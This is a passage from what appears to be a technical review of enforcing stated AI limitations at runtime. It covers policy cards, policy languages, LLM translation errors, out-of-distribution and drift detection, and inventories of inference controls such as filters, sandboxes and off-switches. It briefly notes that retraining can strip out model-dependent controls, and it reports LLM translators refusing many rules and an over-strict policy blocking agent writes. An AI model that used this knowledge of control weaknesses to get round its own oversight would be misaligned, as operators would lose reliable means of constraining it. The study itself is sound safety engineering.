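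Each rule for actions specifies the actor, the attempted action, its target, the condition, and the effect, which must be "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation". There is no "warn" effect, so the hospital would have to express its rule about missing laboratory values as permission to show the score plus a duty to notify the clinician.

A card can also contain exceptions, which need an approver, a justification and a time limit. In Mavračić's example for a system that sorts patients by urgency, remote clinics can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve and someone records a reference for a callback. This is sensible because staff tend to work around a rule if they have no approved way to override it.

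A validator, a program that inspects the card before deployment, rejects cards with missing sections, unknown effects or an end date before the start date. It also rejects a card under which the system would delete its logs before the next review was due. These checks would catch many clerical errors. But the schema defines a rule's condition as plain text, and none of the checks Mavračić lists interprets that text. A rule with the condition "patient seems suitable" fits the schema. An exception that lasts 999 years also fits, because the pattern for time limits accepts any number followed by a unit letter.

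The printed examples have gaps and conflicts that a check on form would miss. In the banking card, the agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the risk is low. It must escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or more, a payment to a new payee is 1,000 or more, or one of several other warning signs is present. It must refuse if the customer has failed an identity check or the payee is under sanctions. With no warning signs, a payment of 5,000 to a known payee fits none of these rules, and neither does a payment of 500 to a new payee. A small, low-risk payment to a known payee fits both the "allow" and "escalate" rules if the customer's location does not match.

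The clinical example has a more worrying gap. The system may recommend routine care if its risk estimate is below 0.6, and must escalate if it finds a red flag, has low confidence, lacks vital signs, or the patient is 65 or over with chest pain. Neither rule applies if the system has high confidence in a risk estimate of 0.9 for a patient under 65 with complete vital signs and no red flag. Mavračić printed only some of the rules, so the complete cards may cover these cases. A default of "deny" or "escalate" would also close the gaps, but it would not resolve the conflict over the mismatched location.

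Mavračić wrote cards for banking, clinical and military systems, and they passed his validator. He did not measure enforcement in any live system, and he left translating the cards into an executable policy language to future work. He also suggested that an agent could read its card and enforce the rules on itself. That would move the check into the model's instructions, where Hong and colleagues found many violations.

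### Policy languages

A policy language has an exact grammar for writing conditions, so a program called a policy engine can evaluate them. Two examples are Cedar, which AWS created and uses in its gateway, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. Programmers mostly use both for access control, which determines who may open or change what.

Cedar's tools can check a rule against a list of the fields that exist, so a rule like "patient seems suitable" would fail. They also reject a rule that uses an optional field without first checking that the field has a value. If the hospital had marked age as optional, this check would have forced it to decide how to handle missing ages.

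The hospital would still have to write some code. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so another program must handle warnings and escalations. The hospital's code would also have to calculate the share of missing laboratory values and pass it to Cedar. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*), so a rule that depends on the order of events also needs outside code.

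*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) targets an engine called the Policy Machine, which does not check conditions and leaves that to the surrounding application. Since nearly every stated limitation is a condition, the hospital would have to enforce most of its limitations in the application if it used this type of engine.

### How often the translation goes wrong

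Few clinicians or compliance officers can write policy languages such as Cedar or Rego, so AWS and several research groups use language models to translate written rules into code. The published error rates are for access rules, such as which nurses may read which prescriptions. Model limitations are often vaguer, so they may well be harder to translate.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude on 372 written rules. Given a single prompt, Claude wrote Rego code that passed all their tests for 15.3% of the rules. Their system, which first splits each rule into parts, then checks the field names and repairs the code, did so for 50.3%.

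Most of the failures were refusals. The single prompt yielded code for only 77 rules, and 74% of those programs passed. On the same 77 rules, the staged system passed 91%. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), by the same researchers, had reported that 95.3% of programs compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid code, but that figure left out every rule the system had declined to translate.

A refusal is fairly harmless, because someone notices that there is no code. Errors are more dangerous when the code still compiles. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that the single prompt dropped the condition from three of five rules that limited people to their own records. Of eight prohibitions, only three became an explicit rule to deny access. The other programs denied access by default, so a permission elsewhere could override them. These samples are tiny, but such errors matter a great deal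 for stated limitations. If a translation dropped "not maternity", the hospital's software would run normally and score every maternity patient.

The staged system fixed nearly all of these cases. But it derived its tests from the same reading of the sentence as its code, so a misreading could pass. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by having one language model write the policy and another write the tests. They used the code and documentation of 228 software projects. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the policies were valid in form, but valid policies were often wrong. Their decisions agreed with the tests in 82.0% to 86.5% of cases for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. Some of the disagreement came from faulty tests, since human reviewers confirmed only 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of the tests.

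People make mistakes as well. In the same projects, 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed the official validation tool, depending on the language. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), accuracy at translating requests for changes in access ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% depending on the model, and only the most capable models handled abstract requests reliably. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies* suggests storing each rule with the sentence it came from, so that an auditor can compare them.

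A translation can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues converted the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar and applied it to logs of agents working with medical records. On ordinary tasks, it blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broad coverage, but it also means that those agents could have recorded almost nothing. The two rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. A live agent could have done both after being blocked, but the logged runs were already fixed. The study did not measure how much work an agent could complete under the policy. That matters because developers who find the rules too restrictive tend to switch the protection off entirely, as Mondl and colleagues warn.

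## Which limits can be checked while a system runs?

A correctly translated rule still fails if the software cannot observe what the rule depends on. The hospital could enforce its age limit because a registry held dates of birth, but there is no similar record of whether a transcript contains an invented sentence or whether a manager will use a summary to decide whom to dismiss. The table sorts stated limits by what a check would have to observe, roughly from easiest to hardest.

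| What the check must observe | Example of a limit | Signal available | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes, such as age, language or device | For adults only | Date of birth in the patient's record | The field is blank or wrong |
| The user's identity or licence | For licensed pharmacists only | Login, compared with a professional register | Someone else is using the account |
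| The content of a request | No questions about children's drug doses | A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories | It misses unusual wording and blocks harmless requests |
| The quality of an output | Transcripts may contain invented sentences | Comparison with the recording | The recording is gone, or the error looks plausible |
| Performance over many cases | Accuracy must stay above 85% | Later outcomes, corrections by staff | Outcomes arrive late, and the average hides a weak group |
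| The purpose behind a request | Not for decisions about dismissal | The user's own declaration | The declaration is false |

Software checks attributes and licences mostly by looking up a value. It usually needs a second model to judge a request or an answer, and that model also makes mistakes. Conformal methods can attach a known error rate to a set of possible answers, but only if new cases resemble those used for calibration.

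Checking a model's performance can take a long time because it requires many cases. Suppose a model was right in 90% of validation cases and a clinic wants to detect a fall to 85%. In a sample of 100 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, so a five-point fall could be due to chance. With 400 cases, the typical error is 1.5 points, which makes a real fall easier to distinguish from chance. If the clinic has 20 cases a month, it needs 20 months to collect 400.

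Identity is hard to check because a login identifies an account, not the person typing. In August 2026, OpenAI launched extra protections in ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. A model estimates each user's age from the age of the account, hours of activity, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the age the user states. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Stating an age in conversation was therefore not enough to trigger the switch in these tests, but they do not show how often the model misses real teenagers. The testers were presumably adults, so their other signals may also have looked adult.

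The model can also mistake an adult for a teenager. OpenAI's *our approach to age prediction* says these users can quickly regain adult access by sending a selfie to an identity-verification service.

### Missing and wrong data

A developer might state that a model works on frontal chest X-rays of adults. Hospitals store X-rays in a common format called DICOM, and software could check this limit from the file's header, which has fields for the body part, the view and the patient's age. Several groups have measured how reliable these headers are.

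Many metadata fields in medical images are blank. Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, examined 151,090 imaging studies from two departments of a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. The body part was missing from 32% of all image series and 24% of those that came from a scanner. The field for left or right was missing from 46% of knee series and 88% of hand series. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which 68% of the records had no usable age. Anonymization may explain some of those gaps, but a system still could not have used those records to check whether the patient was an adult.

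A wrong value is worse than a blank because the software can't detect the error. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, looked for the view in one header field of 22,274 X-rays. They found it in 12,580 (56.5%). In 364 of those (2.9%), the field would have labelled a side view as frontal. A gateway that required a recorded frontal view would reject 9,694 images for a blank field and still admit 364 side views. If it let blanks through, it would check little more than half of the images.

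The header can name the wrong body part. Iancu and colleagues explain that staff sometimes choose a preset scanning protocol meant for another part of the body because it gives a better picture, and the header may then be wrong. *Deep Learning–driven classification of external DICOM studies for PACS archiving* cites a 2002 study by Güld and colleagues that found the field wrong in 15.3% of cases. Occasionally the entire header belongs to someone else. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a hospital that misfiled 0.075% of its X-rays.

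Software can instead read the attribute from the image. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* reports that its models distinguished seven body regions almost perfectly. A commercial tool that combines the header with the image was less consistent in ordinary use. Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, found that its body-part labels were correct for 100% of chest X-rays but only 83% of whole-body CT scans, and that it left 17% of abdominal CT scans without a label. The reviewers could see the tool's label while judging it, which may have inflated the accuracy figures.

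A running system can also compare a scan with its header. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a model that measures how well an MRI scan matches its header. When the researchers deliberately corrupted headers, the model detected large errors far more reliably than small ones.

Some limits concern the image itself, such as "not for poor-quality images". The automatic quality check that Selby and colleagues built flagged only 34.0% of poor images, though it passed 96.7% of good ones. It missed scratches and dead pixels but caught every poor image without those faults. A deployer who used this check to enforce the limit would be enforcing a narrower one, against blurred, low-contrast or badly framed images.

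### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are out of scope. A detector that blocks 95% of the out-of-scope requests and 3% of the others would block 190 of the 200, but it would also block 294 legitimate requests. About 39% of the 484 blocked requests would be out of scope.

Now suppose only 20 of the 10,000 requests are out of scope. The same detector catches 19 of them and blocks about 299 legitimate requests, so only 6% of its blocks are correct. Its error rates haven't changed, and legitimate users are hardly worse off than before, but the staff who review the blocks may stop looking carefully because so few are correct.

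The general formula uses the share of requests that are out of scope (*p*), the share of those that the detector catches (*c*), and the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags (*f*):

```
share of blocks that are correct = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))
```

When 20 in 10,000 requests are out of scope, *f* would have to fall from 3% to about 0.19% for half of the blocks to be correct. Catching more of the 20 would barely help, since only one is missed.

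A hospital might want to withhold an AI cancer score from patients with breast implants, because implants hide tissue on a mammogram. In *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment*, Ishwar, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) first tried to find mammograms with implants through headers and clinical records, but about 23% of the resulting labels were wrong. They had deliberately collected many images with implants, so the everyday error rate is probably lower. They then trained detectors on the images and tested them on 1,000 images, half with a visible implant.

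Their smallest detector, ResNetLite, caught 96.4% of the implants and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the other images. On the test set, almost 99% of its alarms were correct. But only 2% to 3% of women in European screening programs have implants. At 2.5%, 10,000 mammograms would include 250 with implants. ResNetLite would catch 241 and raise 117 false alarms, so 67% of its alarms would be correct. For MammoCLIP, a larger detector with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, about 93% of alarms would be correct.

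That 0.2% is one false alarm in roughly 500 images. The interval that Ishwar and colleagues report extends to about 0.5%, and a rate that high would reduce the share to 83%. A balanced test set is an efficient way to measure how many implants a detector finds, but it contains too few ordinary images to measure false alarms precisely, and nearly all the images a detector processes in use are ordinary.

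How many false alarms a deployer can accept depends on what happens to the flagged cases. If a flagged mammogram goes to a radiologist without an AI score, 117 extra readings in 10,000 may be acceptable. A false alarm that leaves a patient's question about medication unanswered does more harm, especially if the patient cannot appeal.

### Why purpose is hardest

Suppose a company's usage policy forbids using a model to choose whom to dismiss. A manager asks the model to rank 30 employees by how clearly they write. The manager could use the ranking to plan a writing course, which the policy permits, or to choose whom to dismiss. The request is worded the same either way, so even the best detector that reads only the request must allow both uses or block both. If nine such requests in ten are for courses, blocking them all stops nine permitted uses for each forbidden one.

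The system can prompt the manager to state the purpose. This helps somewhat because honest people may notice that they are about to break a rule, and a false declaration gives the company grounds to act if it finds out. But anyone planning layoffs can select "training". A manager may also answer truthfully and then reuse the ranking for layoffs six months later.

An account's history offers some clues, but a new account has no history. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a similar weakness in ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered one.

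It is more promising to restrict something observable instead of purpose. If an agent can also operate the personnel system, a gateway can block the function that ends a contract, whatever purpose the manager declared, but it can't stop the manager from copying the ranking into a dismissal letter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach to restricting military use. Chips with tamper-proof enclosures would run certain models only on approved devices, so that a state could show that its civilian AI was running in known civilian data centers. The design is still a proposal, and it would establish only where a model runs, so a military officer could still send the model questions.

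### Controls already on the market

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) classifies twenty mechanisms for governing inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. Ansari used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS to rate each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

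All seven enforcement mechanisms received the top rating:

- licensing and access control for each customer
- filtering of outputs
- restrictions on where inference runs
- limits on the number of requests
- permissions for agents' actions, including rules written as code
- authorization of tools, and sandboxes that isolate them
- an off-switch that suspends a deployment

For four of them (filters, permissions, sandboxes and the off-switch), the rating holds only against users and where the deployer cooperates. Someone who can retrain the model can remove any part of the control that depends on the model's behavior, though controls outside the model may survive. Output filtering was adequate against only two of the twelve types of adversary that Ansari considered, the least capable users and the least capable deployers. No mechanism was adequate against a state running models on its own servers.

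Ansari warns that "deployable" means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. The governance mechanism may still lack evidence outsiders can check or resistance to people trying to defeat it. Sandboxing, for example, has the top rating, but only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox for agents, while the other three companies mostly told customers how to set one up.

The ratings are fairly rough. Ansari searched the documentation for keywords without reading it all, and the AWS evidence came from one guide of about 4,800 pages. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. This adequately supports the claim that products exist, but it is little evidence of how well they work.

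Compared with the table of limits, the enforcement list covers identity, content and actions well. By Ansari's definitions, none of the seven mechanisms tests whether an answer is correct. The closest is a verification mechanism that logs sources and citations, but the model writes the citations and no provider independently verifies them. None of the mechanisms checks purpose either. Ansari considered one called "intent-verified delegation chains" but dropped it after finding no product and at most one academic source.

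### Sharpening a vague limit

The warning "may be inaccurate" cannot become a runtime check because it applies equally to every output. To make it checkable, a developer would have to define what counts as an error in a particular task, then compare error rates for inputs with and without a feature that software can detect. For example, OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer, so OpenAI could publish the rate of invented text for each length of pause. A deployer could then choose a length above which a person has to listen to the recording.

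Ishwar and colleagues report that developers of breast cancer AI models give no accuracy results for patients with breast implants, and that the models' American clearances state no requirement to do so. Implants can reduce the sensitivity of mammography, the share of cancers it finds, by up to 30%. The researchers expect implants to make AI models less accurate too, but nobody can derive a threshold from that expectation.

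Measuring a model's accuracy in women with implants would take many cases. If the model finds about 85% of their cancers, a developer needs around 200 cancers to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. At five cancers per 1,000 women screened, finding that many would require screening 40,000 women with implants, or 1.6 million women in a program where 2.5% have them. Developers could collect known cancers from many hospitals instead of waiting for new ones, but they would still need far more data than for the population as a whole. They would also have to measure false alarms in women with implants who do not have cancer. The stated limitation could then give both error rates and name the detector used to identify the patients it covers.

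The developer of a general-purpose model can't identify the conditions under which it fails for every task its customers might have, so "may be inaccurate" is sometimes the most it can honestly write. A deployer can look for those conditions in its own task by taking several hundred past requests, having staff mark the wrong answers, and checking whether the errors cluster around something the gateway can observe, such as requests in Portuguese or scanned documents. If they do, the deployer can base a rule on that feature, which it should test on fresh requests. If the errors are spread evenly, no check on the inputs will find them, and people will have to review the answers.

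## How can software tell that an input lies outside what was tested?

A rule about age or maternity admissions covers only a limit that someone wrote down. An input can comply with every written rule and still be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data that developers used to train or validate the model. For instance, a patient may have a rare combination of ordinary values, or the hospital may have bought a scanner that produces sharper images. Software can look for such inputs with range checks, distance or density scores, confidence thresholds and conformal tests.

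### Range checks

A range check accepts an input if every attribute lies between the lowest and highest values for which there is evidence:

```
accept if  low_i ≤ x_i ≤ high_i  for every attribute i
```

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues built such checks for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A model searches the drone's camera images for people on the landing site, and the drone must not land if anyone is there. The model's permitted range is an altitude of 20 to 50 meters, a speed of up to 10 meters per second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees. At 60 meters a person covers fewer pixels, so the input is out of range, although the drone itself may fly at up to 100 meters. Torens and colleagues based the limits on the available training data and their engineering judgment. Above 50 meters,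 the model is therefore outside its tested range but may still work.

Range checks are easy to implement and explain, but they treat each attribute separately. Suppose a medical model uses ten yes/no attributes, such as diabetes, pregnancy and a pacemaker. These form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 validation cases would provide about five per combination if evenly spread. Even if the model got all five right for one combination, its true error rate there could be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

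Real cases are not spread evenly across the combinations. If each attribute occurs in 10% of patients, independently of the others, about 1,740 of the 5,000 patients have none of the ten, and roughly 800 of the 1,024 combinations have no validation case. A patient with one of these untested combinations would pass all ten range checks, because "yes" and "no" both occur in the data for every attribute. Only 1.3% of patients have four or more of the attributes, so they barely affect the model's overall accuracy, but a hospital with 10,000 patients would have about 130 of them.

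Continuous values make the problem worse. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They divided relative altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. That makes over six million combinations, about three times the number of rows in their test database. They then removed combinations that were impossible or irrelevant to safety, which reduced the space by roughly 60%. Their method lists every remaining combination that lacks a test, and requires this ratio to reach 1:

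```
coverage of the domain = tested combinations / relevant combinations
```

A combination counts as covered after one test, so full coverage does not guarantee that the system behaves correctly, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge.

A deployer could use a similar list as a runtime check. The software would look up each new patient's combination of attributes and escalate the case if, say, fewer than 30 validation cases shared it. This is feasible with ten attributes, but with 50 almost every patient would have a unique combination, so the software would need to measure how similar two cases are.

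### Distance and density scores

A distance score measures how far a case lies from the center of the validation data, taking account of which values usually occur together. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance:

```
d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )
```

Here μ is the average case, and the matrix Σ records how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together. For two attributes that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

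```
d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)
```

Suppose upper and lower blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8 in the validation data. One patient has both readings two standard deviations above average, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. Another has an upper reading two standard deviations above average and a lower reading two below, which gives 6.3. A range check that allows each reading to be up to three standard deviations from average would accept both patients. A distance limit of 4 would flag only the second, whose readings rarely occur together.

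Distance from an average can mislead if the data form separate groups. If a developer validated a model on equal numbers of newborns and 80-year-olds, the average age would be 40, so a 40-year-old would have a distance of zero even though the data included nobody that age. A density score avoids this by estimating how common similar cases were in the validation data. One method places a small bell curve on every validation case, averages the curves' heights at the new case, and flags the case if the result is below a limit.

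For images, software usually calculates distance from features, the numbers a neural network produces internally just before its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach has a basic flaw, because a network isn't trained to learn differences that its task doesn't require. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance score could pick out dogs. The score's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen outside image (here, a dog) as more unusual than a randomly chosen inside image.

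In larger networks, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by using only the most relevant features. But they needed examples of the outside images to find those features, and the best features for one kind of outside image made other kinds harder to detect. Ishwar and colleagues' breast implant detectors did much better than the dog detector because the researchers trained them on images with and without implants. A deployer can train a detector this way only for a hazard it already knows about.

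### Answering only above a confidence threshold

*Selective prediction* relies on the model's confidence in its answer, typically the highest probability it assigns to any of the possible answers. The system answers if that number reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, which means that it gives no answer and says so. Two quantities describe the result:

```
coverage       = cases answered / all cases
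selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered
```

A higher threshold usually reduces both, as in this invented example with 1,000 validation cases:

| Threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system withholds 500 answers, 410 of which would have been right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral.

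The 2% is also only an estimate. With ten errors in 500 answers, the true error rate could be about 3.4%, so a deployer that has promised its customers 2% needs a stricter threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with a procedure for neural networks that chooses a threshold to keep the true error rate below a set limit with high probability. The result applies only to cases like those used to choose the threshold.

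### Conformal methods

Conformal methods convert a score into a statement about error rates. The deployer first sets aside *n* calibration cases that played no part in training. For each new case, the software counts how many calibration cases have a score at least as extreme, such as a distance at least as large, and calculates a p-value:

```
p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)
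```

If four of 999 calibration cases are at least as extreme as the new case, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Software that flags every case with a p-value of 0.01 or less will on average flag at most 1% of ordinary cases.

This guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which in practice means that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. An ordinary new case is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all the scores, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten most extreme, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

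The calibration set must be large enough for p-values to reach the alarm threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that with n calibration cases, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 49 cases the minimum is 0.02, so an alarm set at 0.01 would never go off. The set should also contain only the kind of input that was tested. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that other cases left in the set usually make the test too lenient. For example, suppose 20 of 999 X-rays in a chest calibration set actually show knees and have very extreme scores. A new knee X-ray slightly less extreme than all 20 gets a p-value of at least 0.021 and doesn't trigger the 0.01 alarm.

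The 1% limit applies to false alarms and does not determine how many strange cases the software catches. A conformal test built on the score that could barely distinguish dogs from cats would still raise few false alarms, but it would probably miss nearly all the dogs.

Developers can use the same calculation to guarantee how often the software's answers include the correct one. The software computes a p-value for how well each possible diagnosis fits the case and keeps those above 0.05. If pneumonia gets 0.62, heart failure 0.08 and a tumor 0.01, it displays the first two. If exchangeability holds, the displayed set will include the correct diagnosis in at least 95% of cases.

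Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the model makes larger errors on its images. The calibration scores still come from the old scanner, so the software excludes correct diagnoses too often, and the displayed set may include the right one in only 80% of cases. Nothing in the calibration data shows this. The guarantee on answers fails when the hospital most needs it, because the model is less reliable on unfamiliar images. An outlier test can still help, since it is designed to detect images from a new source.

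The hospital can recalibrate once it has enough new-scanner images with confirmed diagnoses. *ConfHit* (2026) also refers to extensions for when the mix of inputs changes. These give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which could help if the hospital now treats more elderly patients, but not if the calibration set has no similar cases.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

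A model may handle an unusual input correctly and make an error on one that looks typical. For example, it may correctly read a chest X-ray with a necklace in it, but miss a small tumor hidden behind the heart in a typical-looking X-ray. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the data from errors caused by the model's structure or training, such as failing to learn a traffic sign because of how engineers tuned the model. A distance score is unlikely to detect the second type.

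*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate how well methods detect unusual inputs separately from how well they predict errors. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), recent studies found that methods designed to detect unusual inputs generally do worse at predicting errors. A deployer that wants to reduce wrong answers therefore needs test results for error prediction, ideally on data from its own setting.

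In medical imaging, the results vary considerably between datasets. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) examines eight systems that identify eye diseases from photographs of the retina. In one test, the researchers used validation data to choose a confidence threshold, aiming for 95% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged. This is realistic because a clinic that has just installed a system has no confirmed diagnoses of its own to adjust the threshold with.

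The researchers also tried to correct the systems' confidence for differences in how common each disease was. On one outside dataset, the correction made confidence a better guide to errors for all eight systems. On another, it made confidence a worse guide for six of the eight when the researchers limited the answers to diseases that also occurred in the training data. For one of the six, which averaged the votes of several models, the gap between its error rate and that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all levels of coverage, grew by 2.7 percentage points. Some of these differences may be chance, because the results come from a single random seed. Still, a clinic could not have known in advance whether the correction would help.

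A confidence threshold can't remove errors that a model makes with high confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tests selective classifiers, which withhold low-confidence answers, on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data, and concludes that they become "over-confidently wrong" under such shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures the same problem in satellite images. Across 15 models, an average of 9.9% of test images led to high-confidence errors. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to zero as the images differed more from the originals, and the most overconfident models did worse than if they had answered everything.

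For language models, the software can calculate confidence from the probabilities of the words in an answer, prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or sample several answers and compare their meanings. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The best method had an AUROC of 0.872 in the simplest setting. When the researchers added two more sources of uncertainty, a different method did best, with 0.788.

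Uncertainty seems harder to estimate for long answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests 12 models that accept images and text. On open questions with long answers, scores based on word probabilities averaged about 0.55 to 0.58, and the models' stated confidence was close to chance. Comparing the meanings of sampled answers worked best, but one method with ten samples took 11 times the computation of a single answer.

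A score can also rank answers fairly well without being a usable probability. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), AUROCs, which measure ranking quality, ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's words are under the model, reached 0.71 but had a calibration error of 74%. Because the raw score is so far from the actual chance of being right, a deployer would have to set the threshold using answers that people had marked.

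To see what these figures mean in practice, suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong and the deployer sends the least confident 20% to a person. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

| AUROC | Share of errors sent to a person | Error rate in the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 20% | 10% |
| 0.57 | 27% | 9.1% |
| 0.79 | 56% | 5.5% |
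| 0.87 | 70% | 3.7% |

Even the best of these detectors would leave nearly a third of the errors in answers that nobody reviews. Detectors may work better on larger current models, but a deployer would need to test them on its own task to find out.

### Slow drift and late outcomes

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. Each new patient may look ordinary while the patients as a group become older or sicker. Software can detect this by comparing the current distribution of an attribute with its distribution at validation, for example with the population stability index (PSI):

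```
PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)
```

Suppose 30% of patients were under 50 at validation, 50% were between 50 and 75, and 20% were older. The shares are now 20%, 45% and 35%, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.13. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the value is between 0.1 and 0.25. The hospital can calculate the index every day because it doesn't require patient outcomes. But the index doesn't measure accuracy. The model may work just as well on older patients, and its accuracy can fall while the inputs stay the same, for instance because a new treatment changes who recovers.

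Confirming that a model's accuracy has fallen requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, which may arrive late. For example, a clinic might score 100 kidney patients a month for their risk of needing dialysis within six months. If the model's accuracy drops from 90% to 85% on January 1, the clinic needs about 400 outcomes to detect the drop, so it must wait for the outcomes of everyone scored from January through April. The last of those arrive at the end of October, when the clinic has already scored 1,000 patients with the less accurate model.

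Counting outcomes as they arrive would be faster but misleading. Among patients scored in January, one who starts dialysis in February counts immediately, while one who stays off dialysis can't count until July, so the early data contain too many bad outcomes. The clinic could instead compare the share of January's patients who started dialysis within 30 days with the same share at validation. Even then, if doctors respond to a warning and prevent dialysis, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

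In the meantime, specialists could review a random sample of predictions, though with 30 reviews a month they would notice only a large fall in accuracy. The model's average confidence is a poor substitute for these reviews, since *Beyond Accuracy* found that confidence did not reveal the shifts it tested. If the inputs change, a clinic could review more cases and, if the reviewers find clearly more errors, suspend the model without waiting for October.

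### What the European aviation regulator proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to build several of these checks into AI for aviation. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The paper separates the operating conditions of the whole system from those of the AI component, which may be narrower, as they were for the drone. The component's operational design domain includes the range and distribution of each parameter, and the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. A developer could therefore permit higher altitudes only in good light, a rule that separate range checks can't express.

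The paper contains these objectives for monitoring:

| Objective | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the AI component's output |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs stay within the component's performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether confidence stays within the specified level |
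| EXP-08 | A record of the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | A record of the operational data needed to explain the system's behavior afterwards |

Range checks alone do not satisfy EXP-05, because it also covers the distribution of inputs. EXP-05's separate check on inputs is valuable because EXP-07 depends on the model's confidence, which can remain high when the model is wrong in a new setting. The records should help operators monitor safety, developers detect drift, and investigators reconstruct accidents. EASA does not prescribe a detector for EXP-05 or set a maximum false-alarm rate.

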